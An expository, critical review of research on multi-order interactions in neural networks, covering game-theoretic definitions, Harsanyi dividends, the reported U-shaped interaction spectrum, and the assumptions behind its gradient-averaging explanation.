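# Interaction order in neural networks: the weakness of middle orders and the links to overfitting and adversarial vulnerability

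## Interactions between input variables and the two meanings of their order

Input variables interact when their joint effect on a model's output differs from the sum of their separate effects. *Interpreting and Boosting Dropout from a Game-Theoretic View* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "he is a green hand", in which "green" and "hand" together mean a novice, though neither word does alone. Neural networks depend on such interactions. Researchers classify them by order, which is roughly the number of variables involved.

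Since 2020, Quanshi Zhang's research group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has used this sorting to explain how networks behave. The group reports that trained networks show strong interactions at very low and very high orders and weak ones in between. It also links high orders to overfitting, where a network does much better on its training examples than on new ones, and to adversarial vulnerability, where an attacker causes errors with slight changes to the input. The group's papers use "order" for two different numbers, so the meaning of these reports depends on which one is used. Order can be the number of other variables present while a pair interacts or the number of variables in a combination that acts as a unit, and a network can score high on one and low on the other.

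### Masking and the score of a partial input

Both numbers rest on a device from cooperative game theory, the mathematics of players who earn a reward together. The input variables are the players and the network's score is the reward. To find what a set of variables earns, a researcher keeps those variables as they are, replaces all the others with a fixed baseline value, and runs the network on this masked input. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs*, take the dataset average as the baseline, so that a masked patch of a photograph turns a uniform average colour. (The choice of baseline is itself a source of error.)

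The full set of variables is N = {1, …, n}, S is the set kept, and v(S) is the score on the masked input. So v(N) is the score on the untouched input, and v(∅) is the score when every variable is at its baseline. For a fixed input, v depends only on which variables are kept, so it has 2^n possible arguments. A 224 × 224 photograph has more than 50,000 pixels, far too many to handle one by one, so Deng and colleagues divide each image into a grid of 16 × 16 patches and treat each patch as one variable, giving n = 256. Their two tabular datasets have 12 and 10 variables.

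The score has to be a single number, and the choice of scale can determine whether two variables interact. Deng and colleagues use the log odds of the correct class, log(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability that the network assigns to that class. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness*, use log p. Suppose that p is the product of one factor that depends only on variable i and another that depends only on variable j. The two variables interact if the score is p, but not if it is log p, because their effects on log p add. An interaction therefore depends on the score and the baseline as well as the network.

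### The effect of a pair in a context

Take two variables i and j and a set S of other variables, the context. The pair effect is

Δv(i,j,S) = v(S∪{i,j}) − v(S∪{i}) − v(S∪{j}) + v(S).

Δv is the gain from adding i when j is already present, minus the gain from adding i when j is absent. Suppose the score is 1.0 with only the context visible, 1.5 with i added, 1.3 with j added and 2.2 with both. Then Δv = 2.2 − 1.5 − 1.3 + 1.0 = 0.4, so adding both variables raises the score by 0.4 more than the sum of their separate gains. A negative value means that each variable makes the other less useful, as happens when both carry the same information.

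The pair effect changes with the context. The multi-order interaction, which goes back to *Technical Note* (2020), a short paper from the same group, averages it over all contexts of one size:

I^(m)(i,j) = the average of Δv(i,j,S) over all S ⊆ N∖{i,j} with |S| = m.

Here m is the context order, which runs from 0, where all variables except i and j are at their baselines, to n−2, where they are all present. Averaging I^(m)(i,j) over all m gives the Shapley interaction index, an older measure of how two players cooperate. Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens generalised this index in 1999.

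Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) state explicitly in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* that the same pair of input variables has a value at every context order, from low to high. The order measures how much of the rest of the input is visible. *MogaNet* (2022), which applies the measure to image-recognition networks, describes the order as the "scale of context", a better name than "complexity", the word the Shanghai papers prefer.

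To compare whole networks, Deng and colleagues (2021) define an interaction strength J^(m). They average the absolute value of I^(m)(i,j) over pairs and inputs, then divide by the mean of that quantity over all orders. The order spectrum is the curve of J^(m) against m, which here is the context order. Because of the division, the spectrum always has a mean of 1, so a rise at one order requires a fall at another, and a network whose interactions are all ten times weaker has the same spectrum. I^(m)(i,j) is already an average over contexts, so a pair's positive and negative effects can cancel before the absolute value is taken.

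### The output as a sum of pair interactions

The reason the Shanghai group gives for trusting the measure is that the pair interactions add up exactly to the network's output:

v(N) = v(∅) + Σ_i μ_i + Σ_(i≠j) Σ_m w^(m) I^(m)(i,j), with w^(m) = (n−1−m)/(n(n−1)).

The term μ_i = v({i}) − v(∅) is the effect of variable i alone. Ren and colleagues prove the identity in their 2021 paper. Let φ^(m)(i) be the average gain from adding i to a set of m other variables. Averaging φ^(m)(i) over m gives the Shapley value of i, the standard rule in game theory for sharing out a reward. The Shapley values of all variables sum to v(N) − v(∅). Adding one more variable j to the set changes the gain from i by the pair effect of i and j, so φ^(m+1)(i) − φ^(m)(i) is the average of I^(m)(i,j) over j. Each I^(k) therefore enters φ^(m) for every m above k, which is n−1−k times. Dividing this count by n for the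 average over m, and by n−1 for the average over j, gives the weight.

With n = 2 the identity is easy to check. The only order is m = 0 and its weight is 1/2. The sum runs over ordered pairs, so (1,2) and (2,1) each contribute half of Δv(1,2,∅), and together they contribute all of it. The right-hand side is then

v(∅) + [v({1}) − v(∅)] + [v({2}) − v(∅)] + [v({1,2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅)] = v({1,2}).

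Counting each pair once would leave half of the interaction out.

The weights decrease linearly with m, from 1/n at m = 0 to 1/(n(n−1)) at m = n−2. With 256 patches, one unit of interaction at the highest order adds 1/255 as much to the output as one unit at order 0. J^(m) leaves these weights out. High values of J^(m) at the highest orders therefore mean that pairs interact strongly when nearly all of the input is visible, but those interactions may still contribute only a small part of the output.

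### Harsanyi dividends and subset order

The second meaning of order belongs to a different quantity, which the economist John Harsanyi introduced in game theory in 1963. The Harsanyi dividend of a set S is the effect that appears only when every variable in S is present, after removing whatever its smaller subsets already account for:

U(S) = Σ_(T⊆S) (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T).

For two variables this is the pair effect with an empty context, U({i,j}) = Δv(i,j,∅). For three it is

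U({i,j,k}) = v({i,j,k}) − v({i,j}) − v({i,k}) − v({j,k}) + v({i}) + v({j}) + v({k}) − v(∅).

*Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (2021) describes the dividend recursively. When a variable i is added to S, the dividend of the larger set is the dividend of S computed with i present minus the dividend of S computed with i absent. The score on any masked input is the sum of the dividends of all subsets that are fully present, v(S) = Σ_(T⊆S) U(T), with U(∅) = v(∅). Only one set of numbers satisfies this for all 2^n masked inputs, so the paper calls the dividend the unique faithful measure.

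Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, describe each dividend as a logical AND. In their example, a network recognises a dog from three patches of its face, and the whole effect disappears if any of the three is missing. They define the order of an interaction as |S|, the number of variables in the conjunction, which is the subset order. Dividends can be positive or negative. In a network that classifies three-dimensional shapes, they found that the light and front wheel of a motorbike usually have a positive dividend, while the front wheel, back frame and middle frame together usually have a negative one.

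### How the two orders are related

Dividends determine the multi-order interactions completely. Write each of the four scores in Δv(i,j,S) as a sum of dividends. Any subset that lacks i or j cancels out, and only the subsets that contain both remain:

Δv(i,j,S) = Σ_(T⊆S) U(T∪{i,j}).

Next, average over all contexts S of size m. A particular set T of t other variables lies inside C(n−2−t, m−t) of the C(n−2, m) possible contexts, where C(a,b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. That fraction equals C(m,t)/C(n−2,t), so

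I^(m)(i,j) = Σ_T [C(m,|T|)/C(n−2,|T|)] · U(T∪{i,j}),

where T runs over all subsets of the other variables. Zhang and colleagues proved the same relation in 2020 in other notation, with a recursively defined "reward" for each T that works out to be U(T∪{i,j}). Deng and colleagues, in the 2021 paper, state only its sum over all orders, in which a dividend counts in proportion to 1/(|T|+1). The sum hides what happens at each separate order, and that is the part that matters for reading a spectrum.

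Suppose only one dividend involving the pair is non-zero, and it equals 1. With n = 10, it contributes the following to I^(m)(i,j).

| Variables in the dividend | m = 0 | m = 2 | m = 4 | m = 6 | m = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A two-variable dividend contributes the same amount at every context order m, since the pair has the same effect whatever else is present. A three-variable dividend is weighted by m/(n−2), which grows linearly with m because a larger context is more likely to include the third variable. Every dividend contributes its full value at m = n−2, so the top context order is the plain sum of all dividends that contain the pair, while order 0 includes only U({i,j}). At context order m, dividends of every subset order from 2 to m+2 can contribute.

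So a high context order does not mean a large conjunction. In 2021, Deng and colleagues took their curves to show that a network easily learns interactions in which more than 0.9n variables participate, and has trouble with those in which about 0.5n do. That conclusion does not follow from the formula. Their own example is an edge made of five pixels, in which the interaction between two of them depends on the other three. At context order 3, this pattern contributes 1/56 of its value with ten variables and about one part in 2.7 million with 256. In both cases it contributes its full value at the top order.

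Averaging over pairs also gives a dividend of the same size more weight in J^(m) when it belongs to a larger conjunction. With ten variables there are 45 pairs. A two-variable dividend affects one of them, a five-variable dividend affects ten, and a ten-variable dividend affects all 45.

Because "order" has two meanings, compatible results can look contradictory. In the 2023 paper on sparse interactions, Ren and colleagues selected ten words from each of 1,000 sentences and measured the dividends in three language models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters. High-order dividends were close to zero, and on average only about 30 to 50 of the 1,024 possible subsets had a dividend above 5 per cent of the largest. The same group reports strong high-order interactions elsewhere. Both results can hold for the same network, because "high-order" refers to large subsets in the first and large contexts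 in the second.

### Four functions of ten variables

Simple functions with known answers show how far the two orders can differ. Suppose each of ten variables is present or absent, and the score depends only on k, the number present. OR gives 1 if at least one variable is present, and AND gives 1 only if all ten are. The threshold function gives 1 if at least five are present. Parity, v(S) = (−1)^|S|, gives +1 if k is even and −1 if k is odd.

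Because only the count matters, all pairs and all contexts of the same size give the same pair effect. If g(k) is the score with k variables present, then

I^(m)(i,j) = g(m+2) − 2g(m+1) + g(m).

This is the second difference of g, which measures how sharply the score bends at that point. For OR, it is 1 − 2 + 0 = −1 at m = 0 and 1 − 2 + 1 = 0 at every higher order. For the threshold, it is 1 − 0 + 0 = 1 at m = 3 and 1 − 2 + 0 = −1 at m = 4.

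| Function | I^(m) for every pair | J^(m) | Dividend of a subset of s variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | −1 at m = 0, otherwise 0 | 9 at m = 0 | +1 for odd s, −1 for even s (s ≥ 1) |
| AND of all ten | +1 at m = 8, otherwise 0 | 9 at m = 8 | 1 for s = 10, otherwise 0 |
| Threshold at five | +1 at m = 3, −1 at m = 4, otherwise 0 | 4.5 at m = 3 and m = 4 | 0 up to s = 4, then 1, −5, 15, −35, 70, −126 |
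| Parity | +4 for even m, −4 for odd m | 1 at every m | (−2)^s |

The decomposition of the output holds for all four. For OR, the ten single effects add up to 10 and the 90 ordered pairs subtract 1/10 each, which leaves 1. The threshold has no single effects, and its pairs add up to 90 × (6/90) − 90 × (5/90) = 1.

The two orders agree only for AND, where both are the highest possible. OR has the lowest possible context order because once one variable is present, the others add nothing, so the pair effect is zero in every non-empty context. Yet all 1,023 of its non-empty subsets, including the set of all ten variables, have a dividend of absolute value 1. This is because writing the redundancy as a sum of conjunctions takes corrections at every subset size. Ren and colleagues (2023) list OR among the cases where dividends are not sparse, and give the example of a network that detects the sky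 from any one of many blue patches.

The threshold function is the clearest case of strong middle context orders. The two non-zero orders have opposite signs because the score bends upward just before the fifth variable is added and flattens just after. A network would behave somewhat like this if its score rose sharply once about half of an image was visible and changed little afterwards. Even so, the threshold function's largest dividend in magnitude is that of all ten variables. It is −126, although the function's values stay between 0 and 1.

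Parity is the extreme case of dependence on every variable, since flipping any one of them reverses the output. Its order spectrum is flat, with J^(m) equal to 1 at every order. The number of pairs present is a very simple function, with a dividend of 1 for each pair and 0 for any larger set, but its pair effect is 1 at every order, so its spectrum is flat too. Parity's pair effects differ by alternating in sign, but J^(m) uses absolute values, so the two functions have the same order spectrum.

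Whether an interaction is of low or high order also depends on which state of the variables counts as present. Swapping the input and the baseline moves the value at order m to order n−2−m, which reverses the whole spectrum. For example, the spectrum of OR is the reverse of the spectrum of AND, with the opposite sign.

### What a U-shaped spectrum means

In a U-shaped spectrum by context order, two variables strongly affect each other's contribution when almost all the other variables are at their baselines or almost all are present. When about half of the others are present, the two variables' effects on the score are nearly additive, at least on average over contexts. For any network, as for the four functions, the signed average of I^(m)(i,j) over pairs equals the second difference of the average score with respect to the number of variables kept. An average score that bends sharply near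 both ends and is nearly straight in between therefore favors a U-shaped spectrum. It does not guarantee a weak middle, because J^(m) takes absolute values before averaging over pairs. Interactions of opposite sign in different pairs then no longer cancel, which can raise the strength at any order, including the middle ones.

The left end of the U is the average size of the two-variable dividends, and the right end pools dividends of every size, so neither end identifies large conjunctions. The descent from the left end to the middle does carry information about them. The contribution of any single dividend never shrinks as m grows, so if all dividends containing a given pair had the same sign, the strength of that pair could only stay level or rise. A falling curve therefore requires dividends of opposite sign, with larger subsets offsetting smaller ones. In arguing that dropout, which switches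 off random units during training, weakens interactions, Zhang and colleagues assume that the contributions from most subset sizes share a sign for a given pair. If this were true of all subset sizes, the left half of the U could not occur.

A function whose conjunctions have at most three variables can produce the whole shape. For example, if n = 10, every pair has a dividend of 1 and every triple has a dividend of −1/4, then each pair belongs to eight triples and I^(m)(i,j) = 1 − m/4. This falls from 1 at m = 0 to 0 at m = 4 and −1 at m = 8. Its absolute value forms a symmetrical V, which gives J^(0) = J^(8) = 1.8 and J^(4) = 0.

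In that function, the pair effect is zero in every context of four variables. A different function reaches the same average by cancellation. Suppose i and j together add 1 to the score when a third variable k is present and subtract 1 when k is absent. The only dividends are then −1 for the pair and +2 for the triple, and I^(m)(i,j) = −1 + m/4, which is also zero at m = 4. But the pair effect is +1 in the 35 contexts of four variables that include k and −1 in the 35 that do not. A weak middle in the order spectrum can arise in either way, and distinguishing the two cases requires the separate values of Δv(i,j,S) before averaging.

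## Strong interactions at low and high orders, weak ones in between

The Shanghai group introduced the multi-order interaction in 2020 and reported the U-shaped spectrum in 2021. The group's first measurements, which Zhang and colleagues made for their study of dropout, showed no U, because low context orders held most of the interaction strength.

### The first measurements, in a study of dropout

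In theory, dropout should weaken large patterns more than small ones. Suppose units i and j form patterns with q other units from a context of ten, and dropout keeps five of those ten active. The average contribution of these patterns falls to C(5,q)/C(10,q) of its original value, which is 1/2 for q = 1 and 1/12 for q = 3. To see which interactions dropout affects in practice, Zhang and colleagues needed a measure that separates small contexts from large ones.

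They took it from *Technical Note*, which has no experiments of its own. The note's example is a pair of eyes, which should interact only when the rest of the face is visible. Because I^(m)(i,j) mixes patterns of different sizes, the note also proposes a "purified" version, J^(m), which sorts interactions by subset order. It averages the Harsanyi dividends of all sets that contain i, j and exactly m other variables. The group did not use this version for its later spectra, and reused the symbol J^(m) for the interaction strength.

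Zhang and colleagues measured VGG-11 and VGG-19, two convolutional image-recognition networks, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. Their variables were the activations just before the dropout step, with a baseline of 0. During training, they tracked five orders from 0.1n to 0.9n. Each order stood for a band of context sizes; 0.1n, for example, covered 0 to 0.2n. Low-order interactions made up most of the total, and dropout reduced them.

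This result is compatible with a U-shaped spectrum for the input, because bands this wide would dilute a rise confined to the last tenth of the range, and units inside a network need not interact the way image patches do. But it means that the U shape is a finding about input variables and may not hold for internal units.

### How the spectrum is measured

Deng and colleagues presented the U-shaped spectrum in a talk at ICLR 2022, a leading machine-learning conference. An exact spectrum of an image network would take an average over every context, every pair and every image, which is far too much to compute. In their 2021 paper, Deng and colleagues therefore estimate it from a sample:

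1. They choose 50 images that the network classifies correctly. For CIFAR-10 they take five from each class. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of it, they take images from 50 different classes.
2. They divide each image into 16 × 16 patches.
3. From each image they draw 200 pairs of patches, with the two patches of a pair at most two patches apart.
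4. For each pair they draw 100 random contexts at each of 13 sizes: 0, 0.05n, 0.1n, then every tenth up to 0.9n, then 0.95n and n.
5. For each context they run the network on four masked images (with both patches of the pair, with either one, and with neither) and compute the pair effect from the log odds of the true class.
6. They average the pair effect over the 100 contexts and compute J^(m) from the results.

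Computing a single spectrum takes about 44 million runs of the network. The last context size must be n−2, not n, because two patches are always set aside as the pair.

The phrase "16×16 patches" must describe a grid of 16 by 16 patches, although in work on vision transformers it usually means patches that are 16 pixels wide. A CIFAR-10 image is only 32 pixels wide, so patches of that size would leave four variables and three possible context orders, too few for 13 sizes. With a 16 × 16 grid, a patch is 2 × 2 pixels in CIFAR-10, 4 × 4 in Tiny-ImageNet and 14 × 14 in a standard ImageNet image. The 13 sizes come to 0, 13, 26, 51, 77, 102, 128, 154, 179, 205, 230, 243 and 254 patches.

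The definition of J^(m) averages over all pairs, but step 3 restricts the image sample to patches within two patches of each other. These make up at most 2,610 of the 32,640 pairs in a grid of 256 patches, or 8 per cent. Deng and colleagues restrict the sample because networks usually have stronger interactions between neighbouring patches. The image curves therefore show how the surroundings affect the interaction between two nearby parts of an image, but not between distant parts such as the head and tail of a horse.

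The contexts are also unlike anything a viewer normally sees. A random context of 128 patches is scattered over the whole picture, with about half of every region visible and the rest an even colour. Deng and colleagues explain the middle orders in their 2025 paper using contexts such as a bird's head with part of its body, but a random draw is very unlikely to produce such a coherent partial view.

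The tabular networks allow a much more complete measurement. Deng and colleagues used 100 examples from each dataset, every pair of variables, and again 100 random contexts for each order. With ten variables, no order has more than 70 different contexts, and with twelve, none has more than 252. The samples therefore cover a large share of what exists, whereas an image has about 10^75 contexts of the middle size. (Repeated estimates for the image networks differed by less than 10 per cent on average, though agreement between repeats does not rule out a consistent error.)

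### The curves of 2021

The 2021 set includes six convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNets with 18, 20, 50 and 56 layers) trained on the three image datasets. It also includes two multilayer perceptrons, plain networks without convolution, one with five layers and one with eight. Deng and colleagues trained the perceptrons to predict income from census records with 12 variables and to detect commercials in television news data with 10 variables.

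The paper plots the interaction strengths as curves, without a table of values, and summarises them by range. J^(m) is usually high when the context order is below 0.1n or above 0.9n, and usually low near 0.5n. For an image, this means that two neighbouring patches interact strongly when fewer than about 26 or more than about 230 of the other patches are visible, and weakly when about 128 are.

The interaction strength at each order is divided by the network's own average, so "high" and "low" are relative to that average. Six of the 13 context sizes lie at or beyond 0.1n and 0.9n, though these two regions cover only a fifth of the range. If the average is taken over the 13 sizes, almost half of its terms come from the two ends. This changes the height of the whole curve but not its shape, so the ratio between an end and the middle is more informative than either value alone.

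A few images with very large interactions could in principle produce the average curve, because J^(m) sums strengths over images before dividing. Deng and colleagues checked this by dividing within each image first and then averaging. The curves changed little and still dipped in the middle, which is good evidence that the shape is common among the sampled images. However, the network classifies all of these images correctly, so the curves don't show whether the interactions behind its mistakes have the same spectrum.

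The curves differ mainly at high orders, which are stronger in the tabular networks than in the image networks. Deng and colleagues suggest this may be because image classification depends mostly on low-order interactions and tabular classification on high-order ones, which would force the networks to learn them. The comparison cannot settle this, because the two groups also differ in architecture, number of variables and choice of pairs (the tabular curves use all pairs, the image curves only close ones). Any of these differences could raise the tabular curves at high orders.

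The number of variables also affects how the curves are described. With 10 variables the largest context order is 8, and with 12 it is 10, so neither tabular network has an order above 0.9n. The right-hand end of their spectra must therefore refer to the last one or two orders. An order of 0.1n means one variable in a table and 26 patches in an image, so the curves have the same U shape in both cases although the contexts differ greatly in size.

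### Transformers, point clouds and language models

In December 2025, Deng and colleagues extended the measurements to other architectures and kinds of data. Many of the new networks are transformers, which process an input as a sequence of pieces and let each piece draw on all the others. Others classify point clouds, which represent an object's shape as a set of points in space.

| Input | Networks | Datasets | First reported |
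|---|---|---|---|
| Images | AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-18/20/50/56 | CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet, ImageNet | 2021 |
| Tables | Five- and eight-layer perceptrons | Census income, television commercials | 2021 |
| Images | GoogLeNet | The same three image datasets, as a group | 2025 |
| Images | ViT, DeiT, PVT, TNT, Swin | Tiny-ImageNet, ImageNet | 2025 |
| Point clouds | DGCNN, GCNN, PointConv, PointNet, PointNet++ | ModelNet10, ShapeNet | 2025 |
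| Text | BERT, DistilBERT, XLNet, ALBERT | SST-2, AG News, CoLA | 2025 |

Excluding GoogLeNet, the additions cover 32 combinations of network and dataset: ten with vision transformers, ten with point clouds and twelve with text. Deng and colleagues report the U shape in all of them and call it universal, whereas in 2021 they wrote only that networks "usually" show it.

The vision transformers are the most informative addition. A convolutional network builds its output from small neighbourhoods, which might make neighbouring patches in particular behave unusually. A transformer such as ViT can relate distant patches from its first layer, so if its spectrum has the same outline, local convolution cannot be the whole cause. The text and point-cloud networks extend the argument to inputs that are not grids of pixels.

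The weak middle could still come from the way interactions are measured, even across such a broad set. Every spectrum uses the same pair effect, averages it over contexts of a fixed size before taking the absolute value, and replaces the hidden variables with a baseline. If one of these steps tends to produce a weak middle, it will do so in 32 new combinations as readily as in the first few. The new combinations are therefore stronger evidence against attributing the pattern to one architecture than against attributing it to the measure.

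A spectrum counts as U-shaped if its ends are higher than its middle, whether the middle falls slightly below the average or almost to zero. The 2025 paper sets no threshold for how deep the dip must be, so a "universal" U shape does not mean that middle-order interactions are negligible in every network.

### The shape during training

The U appears early in training. In 2021, Deng and colleagues measured a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 after different numbers of epochs (passes through the training data) and reported the same pattern throughout. In 2025, they reported that the shape appears by about epoch 10 and remains stable to the end. They concluded that it comes from the way networks learn and is not a by-product of convergence, and they offer their theorem on averaged gradients as an explanation.

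The interactions could still change after epoch 10, even though the shape is stable. J^(m) is a relative measure, so the overall strength of the interactions could change a great deal without affecting it. The set of strongly interacting pairs could also change completely, as long as the averages over pairs kept the same proportions.

The U's early appearance also does not show that learning produces it. A network has already changed a great deal after ten epochs, and the U might have been there before training began. The decisive test is to measure the same architecture at its random starting weights. A flat spectrum there would favour learning as the cause. If the untrained network already had a U, the architecture or the masking would be a more likely cause, and training would only have preserved the shape.

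### The comparison with human vision

Deng and colleagues also claim in the 2021 paper that the weakness of middle-order interactions reveals a "cognition gap" between networks and people. They use a picture of a horse as an example. With about 5 per cent of the patches visible, they write, people can make out very little. With about 90 per cent visible, they have already recognised the horse and learn little from further patches. Between these points, each added patch is informative. Networks supposedly do the opposite, and the paper lists a clear proof of this difference among its contributions.

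No human data support the claim. The paper describes no participants, recognition task or measured responses, and its illustration shows only what the authors expect people to see. The conference slides of Deng and colleagues repeat the three cases without adding measurements.

The expectation is plausible, since most people would fail to recognise a horse from a dozen scattered patches and would hardly notice if a few were missing from a nearly complete picture. But the comparison is between two different quantities. According to the slides, in the middle case networks extract "weak interactions" and people extract "much information". The information gained from a new patch is a change in the score, whereas an interaction is how much that change differs when another patch is present.

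In a simple example, a viewer looks at a picture with ten parts, and recognition depends only on how many parts are visible. The viewer's score is 0 with up to three parts, rises by 0.25 with each of the next four, and stays at 1 from seven parts onward. Like people as Deng and colleagues describe them, this viewer learns only in the middle of the range. By the second-difference formula for such functions, I^(m) is +0.25 at m = 2, −0.25 at m = 6, and 0 at every other order. There is no interaction at the middle order, m = 4, because each new part adds the same amount whether or not another has just been added.

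Such a viewer should therefore also have weak middle-order interactions. It would differ from the networks at low and high orders, where it has no interactions and they have strong ones. Real viewers are less uniform, since some parts of a horse are more informative than others. Their middle-order interactions would probably not be zero, but their size would have to be measured.

Similarly, a network can have low J^(m) near 0.5n and still extract a lot from a half-visible image. Its score may rise steeply as patches appear, provided that the patches contribute almost independently. Networks' accuracy on partly masked images would be a fairer comparison with human recognition. Deng and colleagues measure that accuracy in a separate experiment, but they collect no human results to compare it with.

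A direct test would show people the same four masked images for each pair and context, convert their rates of correct answers into log odds, and compute the pair effect from those. It would need many trials, because one patch probably has a small effect on human recognition and each estimate combines four uncertain rates. In the main text of their 2025 paper, Deng and colleagues leave out the comparison with people and describe the U as a bias in what networks represent, which is all the measurements support.

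### Measurements outside the original group

This pattern has less independent support than one would expect from the number of networks tested. The 2021 and 2025 papers share their first two authors, Huiqi Deng and Qihan Ren, and their last author, Quanshi Zhang. The 2025 paper tests a wider range of networks, but it is not an independent replication.

*MogaNet*, by a different team, plots J^(m) on ImageNet for convolutional networks with different kernel sizes (a kernel is the small window through which a convolutional layer reads its input), convolutional networks with gates that regulate the flow of features, and transformers. The paper reports that its own network has stronger middle-order interactions than existing designs with large kernels or gates. This suggests that the depth of the dip depends on the architecture, even if its general shape is common.

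The measurement in *MogaNet* is a limited test of the original finding. The paper starts from the premise that middle-order interactions are weak and uses it to motivate a new design, so the researchers had little reason to look for ways in which the finding might fail. They also used the same measure and covered only image networks. Their results can confirm that another team obtains similar curves with the procedure, but not that the procedure isolates a property of the networks. Deng and colleagues have released the code for their 2021 experiments, so another group could repeat them with distant pairs, misclassified images or a different baseline.

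Neither paper by Deng and colleagues measures a large generative language model. The four language models in the 2025 set date from 2018 and 2019, and the experiments use them as classifiers that judge the sentiment of a sentence, the topic of a news item or whether a sentence is grammatical. A generative model chooses among tens of thousands of possible next tokens, often after a very long input, so the spectra of small classifiers are weak evidence about its spectrum.

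The group's 2023 paper on sparse interactions examined larger language models, but only by subset order. Its method could also give their spectra by context order. The scores used to compute the dividends of ten words also determine I^(m)(i,j) for all 45 pairs of those words at every context order from 0 to 8, without sampling contexts or running the model again.

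## The gradient-averaging explanation and its assumptions

Deng and colleagues attribute the weak middle orders to how networks learn. Training adjusts a network's weights in many small steps meant to reduce the loss, a measure of the network's error. The direction of each step comes from a gradient, which lists how much a quantity changes when each weight changes slightly. The proof in the 2021 paper divides one such step among the context orders and shows that the middle orders get the smallest share. An interaction at a middle order is an average over a huge number of contexts, and if the gradients from those contexts point in unrelated directions, they nearly cancel.

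### How one training step divides among the orders

Let W be the weights, L the loss and η the learning rate, which sets the length of a step. For one training example, the step is

ΔW = −η · ∂L/∂v(N) · ∂v(N)/∂W.

Because v(N) is an exact sum of single effects and weighted pair interactions, its gradient is the sum of their gradients, and the step splits in the same way. The part that belongs to the pair i, j at context order m is

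ΔW^(m)(i,j) = −η · ∂L/∂v(N) · w^(m) · ∂I^(m)(i,j)/∂W.

Ten variables form 45 pairs, each with nine orders, which makes 405 such parts. An image of 256 patches has about 8.3 million.

The learning rate and ∂L/∂v(N) are the same for every part, so the size of a part depends on the weight w^(m) and the gradient of I^(m)(i,j). That gradient is the average of the gradients of Δv(i,j,S) over all C(n−2,m) contexts of size m. Deng and colleagues assume that these gradients have a mean of zero, that each coordinate has the same variance σ² at every order, and that the gradients from different contexts are independent. Averaging C independent terms divides the variance by C and the typical size by √C. This gives Theorem 1, by which the typical size of a part is proportional to

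F^(m) = [(n−m−1)/(n(n−1))] / √C(n−2,m).

The first factor is the weight w^(m), which falls steadily with m. The second is smallest in the middle, where the number of contexts peaks. With ten variables, the formula gives these values relative to order 0:

| Context order m | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of contexts | 1 | 8 | 28 | 56 | 70 | 56 | 28 | 8 | 1 |
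| F^(m) / F^(0) | 1 | 0.314 | 0.147 | 0.089 | 0.066 | 0.059 | 0.063 | 0.079 | 0.111 |

The curve is a lopsided U. It falls to about 0.06 at m = 5 and rises only to 0.11 at m = 8, because the weight at the highest order is a ninth of the weight at order 0.

### Contextual variability

The 2025 paper keeps this formula, and Deng and colleagues call the number of possible contexts, u(m) = C(n−2,m), the contextual variability of an order. They argue that contexts near either end of the range differ little, so their gradients point in similar directions and add up. At middle orders, one context may show part of an animal's body, another only its tail and another only background, so the gradients conflict. They conclude in a corollary to the theorem that learning strength decreases as contextual variability increases.

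The corollary is only roughly true. With ten variables, the number of contexts drops from 70 to 56 between m = 4 and m = 5, yet F^(m) also falls. Orders 0 and 8 have one context each, but F^(m) is nine times larger at order 0 than at order 8. The weight w^(m) causes both exceptions.

Counting contexts also greatly exaggerates how much they differ. In a 256-patch image, two random contexts of 13 patches differ on about 25 of the 254 available patches, meaning that one shows the patch and the other hides it. Two random contexts of 127 patches differ on about 127. By this measure, the middle contexts are about five times as varied as the small ones, whereas u(m) is about 7 × 10^53 times as large.

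The interpretation also conflicts with the proof, which treats gradients from different contexts as independent at every order. Under that assumption, the gradients agree no more closely at low orders than at middle orders, and only the number of terms changes. If the gradients do agree at low and high orders, as Deng and colleagues suggest, then independence fails there, and the size of each part would depend on how closely the gradients agree. Neither paper measures this agreement.

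### From ten variables to 256 patches

For the image experiments, where n = 256, the formula gives a curve unlike the measured ones. The measured interaction strength is usually high throughout the regions below 0.1n and above 0.9n, but F^(m) falls to 6 per cent of its order-0 value at order 1 and half a per cent at order 2. At the middle order it is only about 10^−38 of that value, because there are so many contexts. The 2021 paper gives 0.05n and 0.95n as examples of orders with relatively strong learning, but F^(m) at both is about 2 × 10^−11 of its value at order 0.

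Deng and colleagues therefore replace n with a smaller number n' when they compare the formula with the measured curves. They reason that networks represent inputs redundantly, so the dimension of a network's internal features is much lower than the number of input variables. They divide F^(m) and J^(m) by their values at order 0, plot both, and report a close match. The 2021 paper shows this comparison for ImageNet. It requires only that n' be less than n, while the 2025 paper requires n' to be much less than n. Neither paper gives the value used or a rule for choosing it.

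The reason given for replacing n with the smaller n' does not fit the derivation. C(n−2,m) counts the ways to choose visible patches, which does not depend on how redundant the network's features are. Redundancy would make the gradients from different contexts more similar. The formula assumes these gradients are independent, so using n' is a rough substitute for dropping that assumption.

A fit with one adjustable number can still be informative if that number has to match several features of the curve. Here n' sets both the depth of the dip and the height of the right-hand end, which is always 1/(n'−1) of the height at order 0:

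| n' | Lowest value of F^(m)/F^(0) | Value at the highest order |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.059 | 0.11 |
| 16 | 0.0085 | 0.067 |
| 256 | about 10^−38 | 0.0039 |

For n' up to 6, the curve never rises again on the right. For n' of 7 or more it does, but its right end is at most a sixth as high as its left end. A measured spectrum with a weak middle and a higher right end would contradict the formula for every choice of n'.

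A close match across the whole curve would therefore be some evidence for the explanation. But Deng and colleagues judge the match by eye, with no error measure and no comparison with other U-shaped curves. They also choose n' by looking at the measured curves, so the fit shows that some member of this family resembles the data, not that the formula could have predicted the spectrum.

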